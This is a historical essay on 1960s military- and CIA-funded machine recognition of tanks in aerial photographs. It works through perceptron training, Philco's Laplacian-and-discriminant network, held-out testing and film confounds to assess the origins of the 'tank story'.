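# Military-funded machine recognition of tanks in aerial photographs, 1960s to 1990s, and the tank story

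## Why the military wanted machines to read aerial photographs, and how the first ones learned

In a well-known story in artificial intelligence, an army trained a machine to find tanks in photographs. The machine sorted its practice pictures perfectly but failed on new ones. The photographers had taken all the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the machine had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

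The online collection *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that people who tell the story almost never give a source. But from about 1960 American military and intelligence agencies did pay for machines that learned to find targets, including tanks, in aerial photographs. Judging whether any of those programs went wrong in the way the story describes requires some knowledge of how the machines learned and which tests could have caught such a mistake.

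### More film than people could read

Between July 1956 and May 1960 the United States sent U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union 28 times. Whenever film arrived, photo interpreters at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) worked on it around the clock in a run-down building in Washington. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023), a study of declassified CIA papers, quotes their director, Arthur Lundahl, on the workload. By 1958 the staff had grown from around 60 to about 225, and Lundahl thought they had worked 200,000 hours of overtime in that building, roughly what a hundred people working full time would do in a year.

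CORONA, a satellite that dropped its exposed film back to Earth, made its first successful flight on 18 August 1960. That flight covered more Soviet territory than all 28 U-2 flights together, though in much less detail. Seven weeks later Lundahl wrote a memo asking for technical help. He wanted to know whether instruments could pick out objects beyond the normal range of human vision, and whether machines could tell man-made features from natural ones. The final aim was equipment for "locating specific shapes on photography as a means of target recognition". He moved part of his 1961 operating budget to start the work.

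By June 1963 his head of research and development, John Cain, was describing a "performance plateau". Highly trained people were spending their time on a first scan of enormous numbers of pictures in which nothing had changed, or which showed the same place again. Cain thought better equipment for handling and viewing film would not increase output much, because the limit was the supply of people. O'Connor traces this judgement partly to the autumn of 1962, when interpreters had to go through the results of 168 low-level missions that the Navy and Air Force flew over known targets in Cuba in under 25 days.

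The agencies therefore first needed a way to screen large numbers of photographs and pick out the areas a human interpreter should look at. The engineers' promises were fairly modest. *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) proposed a machine that would scan large amounts of mostly uninteresting film for one or a few kinds of object. The CIA centre was considering one such machine in 1963. With the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), it filed a design paper that gave little chance of a machine that could fully interpret photographs. The paper argued that even a preliminary sorting, to cut the volume and spare people boredom and fatigue, might justify the expense.

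### Adding up the light

The basic part of these machines is the threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum passes a set level. In *Automatic Photo Reading*, Hawkins and Munsey reduced each step of photo reading to testing whether the weighted sum of the light coming through a small area of film is greater or less than a given amount. They computed the sums with light and applied the threshold with high-contrast film, which comes out either nearly clear or nearly black.

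A simple example is a picture of three cells in a row, each with a brightness between 0 and 10. In one picture, a dark tank fills the middle cell and there is lighter ground on both sides, so the readings are 8, 4, 8. A second picture shows empty ground and is darker overall, with readings of 5, 4, 5. The two outer cells have a weight of 1, the middle cell has a weight of −2, and the threshold is 4. The tank picture's sum is 8 − 8 + 8 = 8, which is above the threshold, so the output is yes. The empty picture's sum is 5 − 8 + 5 = 2, so the output is no. In effect, this unit measures how much darker the middle is than its neighbours. Because the weights add up to zero, brightening every cell by the same amount doesn't change the sum.

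Hawkins and Munsey considered using a single such unit, shaped to match a car as a dark oblong on a light field, and found that it failed on real photographs. Its threshold had to be so low to accept the least car-like images of cars that it would also accept a long shadow about as wide as a car. Instead, they chained several decisions together, looking first for edges and then for pairs of edges the right distance apart.

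### Learning from mistakes, and learning from averages

In those cases a person worked out what to look for. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted machines that would find the weights themselves from labelled examples. He called these machines perceptrons. The best-known way of training them, error correction, changes the weights only after a wrong answer, moving them in the direction that would have reduced the error.

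Suppose all three weights start at zero and the threshold stays at 4. The trainer shows the unit the tank picture, whose readings are 8, 4 and 8. The sum is 0, so the unit outputs no, which is wrong. The correction adds a tenth of each cell's reading to that cell's weight, which makes the weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. The same picture now gives 6.4 + 1.6 + 6.4 = 14.4, which is above the threshold, so the unit outputs yes.

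The empty picture, with readings of 5, 4 and 5, comes next. The new weights give it a score of 9.6, which is also a yes. That answer is wrong, so the correction subtracts a tenth of each reading from its weight, leaving weights of 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The tank picture now scores 4.8 and the empty one 3.0. Both answers are right, so learning stops. The weight on the middle cell, the only one with a tank in it, is now zero. This example took only two corrections, but Murray found that difficult tasks normally needed several rounds of training before performance levelled off.

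A statistically designed classifier has the same threshold unit at the end but gets its weights by calculation. The designer collects a sample of each kind of picture, works out the average reading in every cell, and gives the most weight to the cells where the two averages differ most. If the averages are 8, 4, 8 for tank pictures and 5, 4, 5 for empty ones, the differences, 3, 0 and 3, can serve as the weights. The average tank picture then scores 48 and the average empty one 30, so the designer sets the threshold halfway between them, at 39. A fuller calculation also allows for how much each cell varies from picture to picture and for cells that vary together. In this example the weights are in the same proportions as the perceptron's, although they were found without trial and error.

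### The Mark I Perceptron

Rosenblatt's group built one perceptron as a physical machine, the Mark I. According to Rosenblatt (1962), the Office of Naval Research had supported the Buffalo work since July 1957, and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center helped with the machine itself. A camera lens projected the picture onto a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. As Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960) explain in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, effectively random wiring connected the sensors to 512 "association units", each of which switched on when the sum of its inputs was high enough. It then sent a signal to a response unit, and the strength of that signal was the adjustable weight. The machine had eight response units, each giving a 0 or a 1.

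So the machine had 512 weights to learn with, and they were its whole memory. Small electric motors set them. To wipe the memory before a new experiment, the operator turned a reset switch, waited about ten minutes until the motors fell silent, then turned the switch again and waited for them to fall silent again.

Each sensor was either on or off, with no grey scale. That ruled out ordinary aerial photographs, which would have become what Murray called an "unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". For the more realistic experiments, his group traced objects from aerial photographs, filled in the outlines to make silhouettes and projected those as slides, sometimes with a second slide of lines or dots as clutter. This left the machine much less to do. The design paper in the CIA file says that existing devices could already name a neat silhouette, and that detection, or finding the object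 in the photograph, was by far the most difficult part.

### Two ways to be wrong

A machine that screens photographs can miss a target by calling it background, or raise a false alarm by calling background a target. Almost any machine can look good if only one of these errors is reported, as Murray's first experiment with letters of the alphabet shows. His group trained the Mark I to respond to the letter X and then tested it on X and nine other letters. It found the X in all ten trials, but it also responded to every E and O, and its false-alarm rate over the nine other letters was 59 per cent.

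Murray remarked that where detection matters enough, a user might accept many false alarms to be sure of finding the real targets. That makes sense for screening, since an interpreter will look at whatever the machine flags but may never look at what it passes over. There is a limit, though, to how many false alarms are acceptable. If 10 areas in 1,000 contain a target, the interpreter would have to check about 584 empty areas at a false-alarm rate of 59 per cent, compared with about 59 at a rate of 6 per cent.

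Murray's group also trained the Mark I on a more military task, responding to an aircraft inside a revetment (a protective bank of earth), with a few empty revetments as counter-examples. It recognised the aircraft in the revetment in 11 of 12 trials. It responded to an aircraft standing alone in 2 of 12 trials, and never to an empty revetment or to a group of sheds and trenches. The group had not shown it the lone aircraft or the sheds beforehand.

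### Tests on pictures the machine has not seen

With enough adjustable weights, a machine can get all its training pictures right and still have learned nothing that carries over to other pictures. The usual protection is a held-out test, which uses pictures that played no part in setting the weights. Researchers understood this well by the time the tank work began. Highleyman (1962), in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, treated design and testing as separate stages and assumed that testing would normally use a different set of sample patterns. He later recalled a Bell Labs reader for hand-printed numerals that was tested this way. The designers adjusted it on half of the samples, and it got 73 per cent of the other half right. Bell Labs ended the project because it concluded that weighted sums of this kind did not suit the problem (Highleyman 2017).

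The 1962 paper, *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, also covers how far to trust the score. Highleyman worked out confidence intervals, the range of true error rates compatible with a given test result, and applied them to other people's published results. Small tests give wide intervals. Murray's 11 out of 12, for instance, would fit a true detection rate anywhere from about 62 per cent to nearly 100. Highleyman also concluded that anyone dividing a fixed stock of samples should never use fewer for testing than for design, and should sometimes use considerably more.

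None of this protects against a confound, which is a property that differs between the two sets of pictures but has nothing to do with the target. In the three-cell example, the confound is the film. The tank picture came from a lighter roll than the empty picture, and the perceptron, which gives the middle cell a weight of zero, learned to measure the brightness of the ground on either side.

A held-out test from the same two rolls will not show this. Another tank picture from the light roll might have readings of 8, 3 and 7, which score 4.5, above the threshold of 4, so the machine would correctly answer yes. Another empty picture from the dark roll might have readings of 5, 5 and 4, which score 2.7, so it would correctly answer no. The machine could go through hundreds of these without a mistake, because dividing a collection at random makes the two halves alike, including in the brightness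 of the film. A bigger test is in a way worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around an accuracy that holds only for those two rolls.

The link between the film's brightness and the presence of a tank doesn't hold on new film. In the last two rows below, the tank is on dark film and the empty ground is on light film.

| Picture | Readings | Score with hand-set weights (1, −2, 1) | Score with learned weights (0.3, 0, 0.3) |
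|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, light roll | 8, 4, 8 | 8, yes | 4.8, yes |
| No tank, dark roll | 5, 4, 5 | 2, no | 3.0, no |
| Tank, new dark film | 6, 2, 6 | 8, yes | 3.6, no (a miss) |
| No tank, new light film | 7, 6, 7 | 2, no | 4.2, yes (a false alarm) |

The statistically designed classifier makes the same two mistakes, with scores of 36 and 42 against its threshold of 39. So the mistakes come from the pictures rather than from trial-and-error learning.

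Some tellings of the tank story have this structure. In the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the researchers hold back half of their 200 photographs and the network gets every one of them right, but it fails on the Pentagon's own pictures. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the cause is two rolls of film that had been developed differently. Either could happen to careful researchers who did a proper held-out test. For any real program, then, it matters more whether the pictures with and without tanks came from the same film in the same light, and whether the machine removed overall brightness before applying its weights, than whether the engineers held pictures back.

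## The Philco experiment on tanks, 1962 to 1964

In the early 1960s the US Army Signal Corps paid engineers at Philco, an electronics company later renamed Philco-Ford, to find out whether a machine could screen aerial photographs for military targets. One of their projects resembles the tank story fairly closely, since the Army funded it, the targets were tanks and a network of threshold units made the decisions. But the engineers calculated the network's weights from samples instead of training it by trial and error, and before applying any weights they processed the pictures in a way meant to remove overall brightness.

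Harley, Bryan, Kanal, Taylor and Grayum reported the preliminary studies in *Semi-Automatic Imagery Screening Research Study and Experimental Investigation*. Its cover is dated 29 March 1963, although people often cite it as a 1962 report. In 1964 Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall presented the work in a talk, *Target Detection in Aerial Photography*, at the WESCON electronics convention on 26 August, and in a paper, *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, in the proceedings of that year's national conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. Harley, Kanal and Randall (1968) explained the reasoning behind the design in *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening*. Kanal looked back on the project in his foreword to a 1991 book on neural networks, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints the passage.

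The Signal Corps was also the main supporter of a different method from 1958 to 1967. This was MINOS, a series of machines at the Stanford Research Institute that learned like Rosenblatt's perceptrons (Nilsson, 2010).

### What the machine had to do

The Philco group wanted a machine for screening only. The group considered small "tactical" targets, such as armoured vehicles, aircraft and artillery, the most important and hardest part of that job. Harley, Kanal and Randall suggested that a computer with the current positions of all enemy armoured vehicles could combine them with data on terrain, bridges and airfields to locate an armoured brigade and perhaps infer its mission.

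To show how demanding this would be, they assumed a set of typical values, any of which might be off by a factor of two or three. The machine has to detect details one foot across. One photograph covers 1,000 by 1,000 feet, which was typical of the pictures the Army supplied for screening research in the early and middle 1960s, so it contains a million separate points. A target with a small border takes up 12 by 25 feet, or 300 points. A tank may face any direction, and a detector still works if the tank is turned up to about three degrees either way, a figure that agreed with Philco's own experiments. The machine therefore has to try 60 orientations at each point. It also has to look for about 100 kinds of target at once.

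Multiplying these gives 1,000,000 × 60 × 100, or six billion chances of a false alarm in every photograph. The three engineers wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 photographs, which allows fewer than two errors per trillion decisions. They counted false alarms per photograph because they expected an interpreter who received a flagged picture to search all of it, not only the flagged spot. They remarked that many researchers of the time considered an accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent very good.

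They also wanted the machine to find 95 per cent of the targets, counting only those in the open without camouflage. In many versions of the tank story, by contrast, the tanks are hidden among trees.

The story also differs from Philco's design in what the machine classifies. In the story, the network classifies each photograph as a whole. Philco's machine was meant to classify a tank-sized window at every point of the photograph. If it had only been responding to bright film, it would have reported tanks almost everywhere in a bright photograph, and anyone looking at the output would have noticed. This check requires running the machine over whole photographs, so it doesn't help in an experiment that only sorts tank-sized samples already cut from the film.

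### From film to black and white

In the scanning arrangement the group preferred, a spot of light moves across the film one point at a time, and a light sensor turns each point into an electrical signal. The signals enter a delay line or shift register, a chain of storage cells in which every signal moves along one cell when a new one arrives. Harley, Kanal and Randall compared it to a tape winding around a drum. If each turn holds one line of the scan, neighbouring points in the photograph are also neighbours on the drum. Wires attached to a small patch of the drum read a rectangular window of the picture, and the window moves across the photograph as the tape advances. The designers could connect as many target detectors to those wires as they could afford, so one scan would serve for many kinds of target.

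The readings needed preparation before the detectors used them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* says that the group's preliminary studies looked at ways to correct pictures for brightness and the aircraft's altitude, and to reduce objects to silhouettes or lines. By 1964 Kanal and Randall were using an operation called the Laplacian to turn photographs into pure black and white.

A Laplacian compares each point with the points around it. In its simplest form, with four neighbours, the formula is

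L = left + right + above + below − 4 × centre

Suppose a point has a reading of 120 and its neighbours have readings of 100, 100, 110 and 90. The neighbours add up to 400, four times the centre is 480, and L is −80. If every reading rises by 50, as if the whole picture were brighter, the neighbours add up to 600, four times the centre is 680, and L is still −80. A steady slope in brightness does not affect L either. If the readings from left to right are 90, 100 and 110, with 100 above and below, the neighbours add up to 400 and L is 0. The 1963 report states that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale as well as low-spatial frequencies". Low spatial frequencies are changes that spread gradually across a picture, and the report says they matter little for screening.

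Multiplying the readings, which changes the contrast, does alter L. If every reading in the first example goes up by half, the neighbours add up to 600, four times the centre is 720, and L is −120. Whether this alters the black-and-white picture depends on the threshold. If the machine marks a point black whenever L is below −100, this point is white in the original picture and the brighter one, but black in the one with more contrast. If the threshold is zero, the point is black in all three, because only the sign of L counts. A threshold that scales with each picture's contrast would also cancel the change.

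The group's later accounts do not explain how it set the threshold, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* calls the 1964 description of the Laplacian "somewhat opaque". These details matter because a Laplacian removes a constant added to every reading, but daylight and film can also change the contrast. If the sunlight on a field doubles, so does the difference between the light from a dark tank and the light from pale grass. Film partly corrects for this because its darkness follows roughly the logarithm of the light that reached it. Doubling the light therefore adds a constant to the film's darkness, which a Laplacian of that darkness would remove. But leaving the film in the developer for longer increases the contrast, which the Laplacian would not correct. If the Philco engineers had been working with the two differently developed rolls in Minsky's version of the story, a Laplacian with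 a fixed threshold might not have kept the difference in development from affecting their results.

A Laplacian does not remove shadows either. On evenly lit ground with a reading of 100 everywhere, L is 0. If a shadow with a reading of 40 falls across that ground, a sunlit point at its edge has neighbours of 100, 100, 100 and 40, so L is 340 − 400 = −60. The shaded point on the other side of the edge has an L of 220 − 160 = +60. The operation picks out the edge of a shadow just as it does the edge of a tank. Sunlit ground would therefore have more marks than the same ground under cloud, even though the operation had removed the average brightness.

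### Small blocks and calculated weights

A single threshold unit covering the whole window would need 300 weights, one for each point. A more powerful "quadratic" classifier, which also weighs every pair of points, would need about 45,000. Harley, Kanal and Randall thought the quadratic classifier might do worse, because there would usually be few photographs of any enemy target, and estimates of so many weights from so few samples would be mostly noise.

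The obvious alternative was a network with several layers of simple units. Nilsson notes that H. David Block, a mathematician working with Rosenblatt, had proved that error correction always finds weights that separate the training pictures perfectly if such weights exist. The proof covered only a single layer of adjustable weights. A paper by Block, Knight and Rosenblatt dealt with networks with more than one such layer, but Kanal remembered it as "murky indeed", and it gave no training procedure that was sure to settle on an answer. So in 1962 and 1963 the Philco group looked for a way to design a layered network by calculation.

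It divided the window into small overlapping blocks and gave each block its own threshold unit. The idea was that the telling details of a vehicle would be local, like the strokes of a printed letter, although for tanks nobody could list the strokes in advance. In the example that the group worked through in 1968, each block measures 5 by 6 points, neighbouring blocks overlap by about half, and 27 blocks cover the window. In a black-and-white picture each of the 30 readings, x₁ to x₃₀, is either 1 or 0. The unit for that block answers yes if

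w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ > t

where the w's are the weights and t is the threshold.

Kanal recalled only that the weights came from "statistical methods", and the 1968 paper refers to linear discriminant functions without printing a formula. The standard formula for two kinds of sample goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1936. It chooses the weighted sum that pushes the two averages as far apart as possible, compared with the spread within each kind:

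w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ is the list of average readings for tanks, and m₀ is the list for background. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each reading varies and how much each pair of readings varies together, and S⁻¹ is its inverse.

An example with two points shows what the inverse does. Suppose point A is black in 80 per cent of the tank samples and 40 per cent of the background samples, while point B is black in 70 and 50 per cent. The differences between the averages are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. The variance, averaged over the two kinds of sample, is 0.20 for A and 0.23 for B. If A and B vary independently, the weights are 0.4 ÷ 0.20 = 2.0 for A and 0.2 ÷ 0.23 = 0.87 for B. But if they tend to be black together, with a covariance of 0.10, the weights are 2.0 for A and 0 for B, because B is black more often in tank samples only because A is.

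With the threshold halfway between the two average scores, this unit answers yes whenever A is black. It finds 80 per cent of tanks and raises a false alarm on 40 per cent of background, which is poor. The second level of the network exists to combine many poor answers into a better one. It takes the answers from the blocks, f₁ to f₂₇, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, and applies another threshold unit to them:

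v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v₂₇f₂₇ > T

If all 27 block units were as weak as the one above, their errors were independent, and the second level responded when at least 17 of them did, it would find 98.9 per cent of tanks and raise false alarms on 1.3 per cent of background. Real blocks would do worse, because neighbours that share half their points will often be wrong together. Even the ideal false-alarm rate is nowhere near the requirement, since it would produce about 13,000 false alarms over the million points in a single photograph, for one kind of target in one orientation.

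The engineers could use the same tank pictures to design all the blocks, but they wanted a separate set for calculating the weights of the second level. A block unit performs better on the samples used to design it than on new ones, so a second level designed on those samples would rely too heavily on the blocks. The network in the example has 837 weights, far more than the 300 of a single unit. But Harley, Kanal and Randall judged the whole task roughly as hard as designing one unit with 57 inputs, because each calculation involves only about 30 weights.

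Small blocks also help keep the covariance matrix invertible. When there are fewer samples than readings, the matrix has no inverse and Fisher's formula cannot be used. In a 1972 survey of pattern analysis systems, Kanal mentioned that the imagery-screening work had led to a way around this, a "pseudo-estimate" of the matrix, which had given excellent results on some problems but not all.

The group's descriptions of the network differ slightly. In 1991 Kanal wrote that the block units fed "two additional levels" of decision units, and also that the group had called these two-layer networks. The 1968 design has only one level after the blocks. This difference does not affect whether the network could have picked up a confound, because the weights in every version were calculated from the same sort of samples.

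### What is known of the results

The 1964 conference paper is the public record of the tank experiment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that the 1964 paper's image counts match those in the tank story, but it does not print the counts or mention error rates. Neither the 1968 paper nor Kanal's foreword gives the number of tank and background samples, how they were divided between design and testing, or the share of tanks the network found.

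If the Philco experiment was about as large as the one in Yudkowsky's version, with 50 tank pictures and 50 background pictures held back for testing, it was too small to show much by the engineers' own later standards. A perfect score would show only, with 95 per cent confidence in each case, that the network found at least 94 per cent of such tanks and gave false alarms on less than about 6 per cent of such backgrounds. The screening machine needed a false-alarm rate billions of times lower.

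The evidence on the quality of the testing is somewhat better. In 1968 Harley, Kanal and Randall took for granted that test samples must be independent of the samples used in the design. They supported this with a graph of one block unit's scores on design samples and new ones, which showed that testing on the design samples underestimated its error rate. So the group tested parts of its network on held-out samples and knew how large the difference could be. But such a test would not have revealed a difference in film between the tank and background samples.

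The lighting is harder to judge. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds no failure in the 1964 paper and doubts that a network working on black-and-white pictures could have picked up overall brightness. It says the photographs appear to have been taken from too low to show clouds, and in similar, possibly controlled, lighting. That judgment is based on how the pictures look, not on a record of dates and weather. The low altitude also doesn't rule out a difference in lighting, because clouds above the aircraft would be out of the picture but would still shade the ground. In most versions of the story, the network tells the photographs apart by the light on the ground.

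Whether the network could have learned the weather instead of the tanks depends on where the background samples came from. Since a screening machine has to pick a tank out of the field around it, the natural way to collect background is to cut windows from the same photographs as the tanks. Tank and background samples would then share the same roll, hour and weather, so the light would not distinguish them. If the engineers took their background from other flights, only the Laplacian could have kept the network from using differences in weather to tell the samples apart.

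### Classified reports and a rival technology

According to Kanal's foreword, the method worked well enough on tanks that the Army agency in charge classified the final reports of the previously unclassified project, so the researchers could not publish the results. The agency had also promised money for the next stage, but it became "enamored" of coherent optical filtering and gave the money to a group working on that instead.

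Kanal worked on the experiment, and no other participant's account contradicts his. But he was writing about his own work nearly three decades later, and the classification is weaker evidence of success than he suggests. The Army could have had other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the photographs or hiding its attempt to find tanks by machine. An agency delighted with the results might also have been expected to pay for the next stage. None of this points to the kind of failure described in the tank story, and Kanal recalled no such failure. But the best evidence of how well the network performed went into reports that outsiders could not read.

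Optical filtering was meant to search a whole photograph at once. Light passes through the film and then through a reference pattern of the target, and the brightness at each point of the output shows how closely that part of the photograph matches the pattern. "Coherent" systems use light whose waves are in step, such as laser light. The Philco group had proposed an electronic system, and its Air Force-supported 1968 paper is largely an argument that optical filtering could not do the job.

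Speed was part of that argument. A general-purpose computer that spent a microsecond on each reading would need about 21 days for one photograph. An optical system would compare all 300 points of a window at once, but would have to take the 100 targets and 60 orientations one at a time. Its output would also have to be scanned point by point, because Harley, Kanal and Randall knew of no device with enough resolution that could decide which points were bright enough across the whole output at once. A photograph would therefore take an hour and forty minutes. They estimated that their own system, with 100 electronic detectors working in parallel, would take six seconds.

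The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of electronics because it assumes that Philco's scanner would run ten times as fast as the optical system's. At equal speed, the optical system would take ten minutes. The six-second figure also seems to ignore that the proposed machine would scan every point twice to save on storage, which would double the time to twelve seconds. Even at six seconds, the machine would fall behind. An aircraft flying at 600 knots and 2,000 feet would take a picture every 0.6 seconds, so each hour of flight would require ten hours of processing. Opinion on optics remained divided. In *A Comparison of Analog and Digital Techniques for Pattern Recognition* (1972), Kendall Preston of the Perkin-Elmer Corporation still judged optical and other analog machines clearly cheaper and faster for some tasks of this type, and thought that digital computers might need three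 decades to overtake them.

The engineers also objected to the accuracy of optical filters. A filter made from one example of a target is in effect a set of weights calculated from a single sample, which they considered hopeless for this task. Turning the filter while adding up the results could not replace the search through 60 orientations, because that amounts to using a single blurred filter made by spinning the target about its centre.

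The engineers criticized learning machines almost as strongly. If all the samples are available from the start, they argued, going through them repeatedly can at best produce weights that a suitable calculation would have given immediately, and many learning methods arrive at weights close to Fisher's. This is true of the least-mean-squares rule that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff developed at Stanford, but less true of Rosenblatt's error correction, which stops at the first weights that classify every training picture correctly. The engineers acknowledged that learning has an advantage when samples arrive one at a time or conditions keep changing.

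The 1968 paper ends by working out how much testing it would take to prove that a screening machine works. A machine that finds exactly 95 per cent of tanks has about a 5 per cent chance of finding 59 in a row, so confirming the 95 per cent requirement would take at least 59 tanks with no misses, or 93 with one miss. To confirm the false-alarm rate, a machine with all 100 detectors would have to process about 300 photographs without a false alarm, and a machine that looked only for tanks would have to process 30,000. This would have taken many years on a computer of the time. Harley, Kanal and Randall concluded that published scores of 90, 95 or even 99.9 per cent, "more often than not, demonstrate that a technique is not applicable", and that only a nearly full-speed prototype could show whether a machine works. The prototype they had in mind would process one photograph a minute and finish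 the 300 in five hours.

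## Other tests of the 1960s and early 1970s

While the Philco group calculated its weights, other contractors, including the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built the MINOS machines, still found theirs by trial and error. In 1963 the CIA's photographic centre began to examine two learning machines for its own use. Few of these efforts got as far as a test on pictures of tanks. In the best-documented of those tests, the machine was right 84 per cent of the time, but labelling every picture "tank" would have scored almost as well.

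### Taking the detail out of a photograph

The Army wanted SRI to find ways of storing the positions of landscape features, such as road junctions and oil tanks, so that a user could retrieve every feature of one kind within a chosen area. Brain, Childress and colleagues (1960) described the first months of the work in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, and the only tanks in their photographs were oil tanks.

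They doubted that a recognition machine could handle a whole aerial photograph, so they began by simplifying the picture. They wanted to keep roads, rivers and the outlines of buildings but remove the texture of fields and woods. The obvious method, reprinting the photograph on high-contrast film until every point was either black or white, lost too much because a single brightness level separated black from white across the whole picture. The exposure time set that level.

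A second method worked better. The group made a positive print from each negative, on film that reversed its tones exactly. Laid on top of each other, the two images cancelled out to an almost even grey. The group then left a small gap between them, put them on a turntable and lit them from an angle of 45 degrees. Light passed through wherever the tone changed abruptly, so the new print showed only outlines. The width of the gap set the size of the smallest object that remained visible. With a gap of 0.085 inches, oil tanks a tenth of an inch across on the film showed up fairly well, but six tanks half that size disappeared.

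The process used film to do roughly what Philco's Laplacian did numerically, and it had the same trouble with shadows. If a building's roof matched the ground around it, only the half of its outline along the shadow appeared. Under cloud, with no shadow, such a building would presumably not have appeared at all.

Brain and colleagues had no machine yet that could read the results. They were building a small one to test the magnetic parts, and it was about 40 per cent complete. Its input was an 8-by-8 grid of light sensors. Each of its 65 threshold units would add up the signals from about ten sensors and would have one adjustable weight, stored in a magnetic core rather than set by a motor as in the Mark I. Five binary outputs would give 32 possible answers. The group estimated that a useful machine needed at least 500 weights. The 8-by-8 input also had only 64 points, compared with 300 in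 Philco's tank window.

The larger MINOS II followed. SRI's catalogue lists a report under the same title by Duda and Munson (1967), so the project lasted at least seven years. However, the catalogue prints the 1960 summary beside that entry, so it does not show what MINOS II could do by 1967. The early work used aerial photographs to test the removal of detail and produced no score for finding a military target.

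### The Perceptron at the CIA's photographic centre

Lundahl's organisation became the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in January 1961. O'Connor found that in March 1963 Lundahl sent Cain a handwritten note asking whether they wanted to support the Perceptron. The question was urgent because the Navy could not pay for the work at the Cornell laboratory after June.

Cain's staff attended a briefing on the Perceptron on 19 March and another three days later on a rival, CONFLEX I, short for "conditioned reflex computer". A younger research group had completed CONFLEX I in November 1962 with Air Force money and had shown it learning to identify pictures of people. In a memo, the staff described the Perceptron work as thorough, fundamental and slow. They thought a group like the one behind CONFLEX might well produce the first practical device. The CIA later released the memo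 with the names of both organisations removed.

By this time the Cornell engineers were putting most of their effort into preparing the picture for the Perceptron. Their computer program compared each point of a photograph with a square frame of points around it. It marked the point as part of an object if its brightness differed from the frame's average by more than a fixed minimum and by more than twice the frame's standard deviation, a measure of how much brightness varied across the frame.

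Suppose the frame has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and the point in the middle has a reading of 4. The difference from the average is 4, which is more than the limit of 2, so the program marks the point. If every reading is halved, the average is 4, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the middle point is 2. The program still marks the point, because the difference is 2 and the limit is 1. Unlike a Laplacian with a fixed threshold, this method allows for changes in contrast as well as brightness, until the fixed minimum applies.

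The width of the frame had to suit the object. On one photograph, a frame 8 points wide broke buildings into pieces, while one 32 points wide ran them together. A ramp for launching seaplanes showed up only with the widest frame. The program then cut out each silhouette, moved it to the centre, turned it until its long axis was vertical and enlarged it to a standard size. This meant the Perceptron did not have to learn every position and direction, but a few stray points, once enlarged, looked convincingly like a building. The engineers planned to catch such cases by recording how much the program had enlarged each shape.

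In December 1962 the laboratory presented the results of a recognition experiment on 720 shapes. The machine correctly identified 444 of 450 aircraft, ships, buildings and tanks (a detection rate of 98.7 per cent) and mistook 8 of 270 other shapes for one of these (a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent). It identified 59 of the 60 tanks, but these may well have been storage tanks, which the design paper in the same file lists among the compact objects the system was to recognise. More importantly, the engineers had made up all the shapes to resemble what the earlier stages should produce. The test therefore left out the effects of weather and film and, like Murray's tracings, the step of finding the object.

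Cain's staff set out their plans that June in the *National Photographic Interpretation Center Technical Development Program* (1963). They called the Perceptron and its relatives "biological computers" and accepted that such machines could make fine distinctions between images. But in their view, all of these machines needed a person or device to bring every image to a standard size and orientation first. Without that step, they thought, the machines were too complicated to train on every variation of a single target. They therefore limited their first goal to screening.

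In January 1966 NPIC awarded what O'Connor says was its first target recognition contract to leave out the Perceptron. According to the written justification, four other systems, including MINOS II, were more promising, but everything developed so far had "serious deficiencies" relative to what interpreters would eventually need. The passage O'Connor quotes gives no scores and does not explain the deficiencies. O'Connor attributes the Perceptron's failure to slow computers, too little storage and too few pictures. The Mark I Perceptron went to the Smithsonian Institution in 1967.

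### A slit, ten filters and a thousand weights

*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a contractor's final report dated 29 April 1966, is the fullest account of a tank test from these years. The CIA released it in 2005 with the contractor's name removed. Prenormalization, which Cain's staff had asked for, meant removing differences in position and direction before the picture reached the recogniser. The engineers had meant to connect their equipment to CONFLEX I, but its disc memory failed, so they simulated it on two computers. Their sponsor also told them to stop designing a working screening machine and concentrate on tests.

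Their scanner used a narrow slit instead of a moving spot. As the slit swept across the film, a sensor measured all the light coming through it at each moment. If plain ground gives a reading of 30 and a dark object lowers it to 18, one sweep might produce 30, 30, 18, 30, 30. Moving the object along the length of the slit doesn't change these readings. Moving it sideways gives 30, 30, 30, 18, 30, which is the same dip a moment later. The scanner repeated the sweep with slits at many angles, so turning the picture mainly changed which sweep contained which dip. Any measurement that ignored the timing of the dips would be about the same wherever the object was and whichever way it faced.

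This works well for an object on plain ground. If the picture also contains a hedge or another vehicle, the slit adds that object's light to the tank's, and the sum changes as the slit turns. According to the 1963 CIA memo, another laboratory, apparently Cornell, had given up a similar scanner because it could not reliably handle several images in one field. The 1966 engineers chose pictures that avoided much of the problem. Each showed a single target or a group of identical ones, with clear outlines, taking up about a tenth of the frame.

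The scanner's signal passed through ten filters. Each filter compared short stretches of the signal with a reference curve, which was a sine wave in most of the experiments, and added one to its counter whenever the match was close enough. The scan reduced the photograph to ten counts.

The computer wrote each count as a row of 100 values. For a count of 40, the first 40 values were +1 and the other 60 were −1. Ten filters gave 1,000 values, each with its own weight. The weights started at zero, and the computer corrected them after errors much as a perceptron does.

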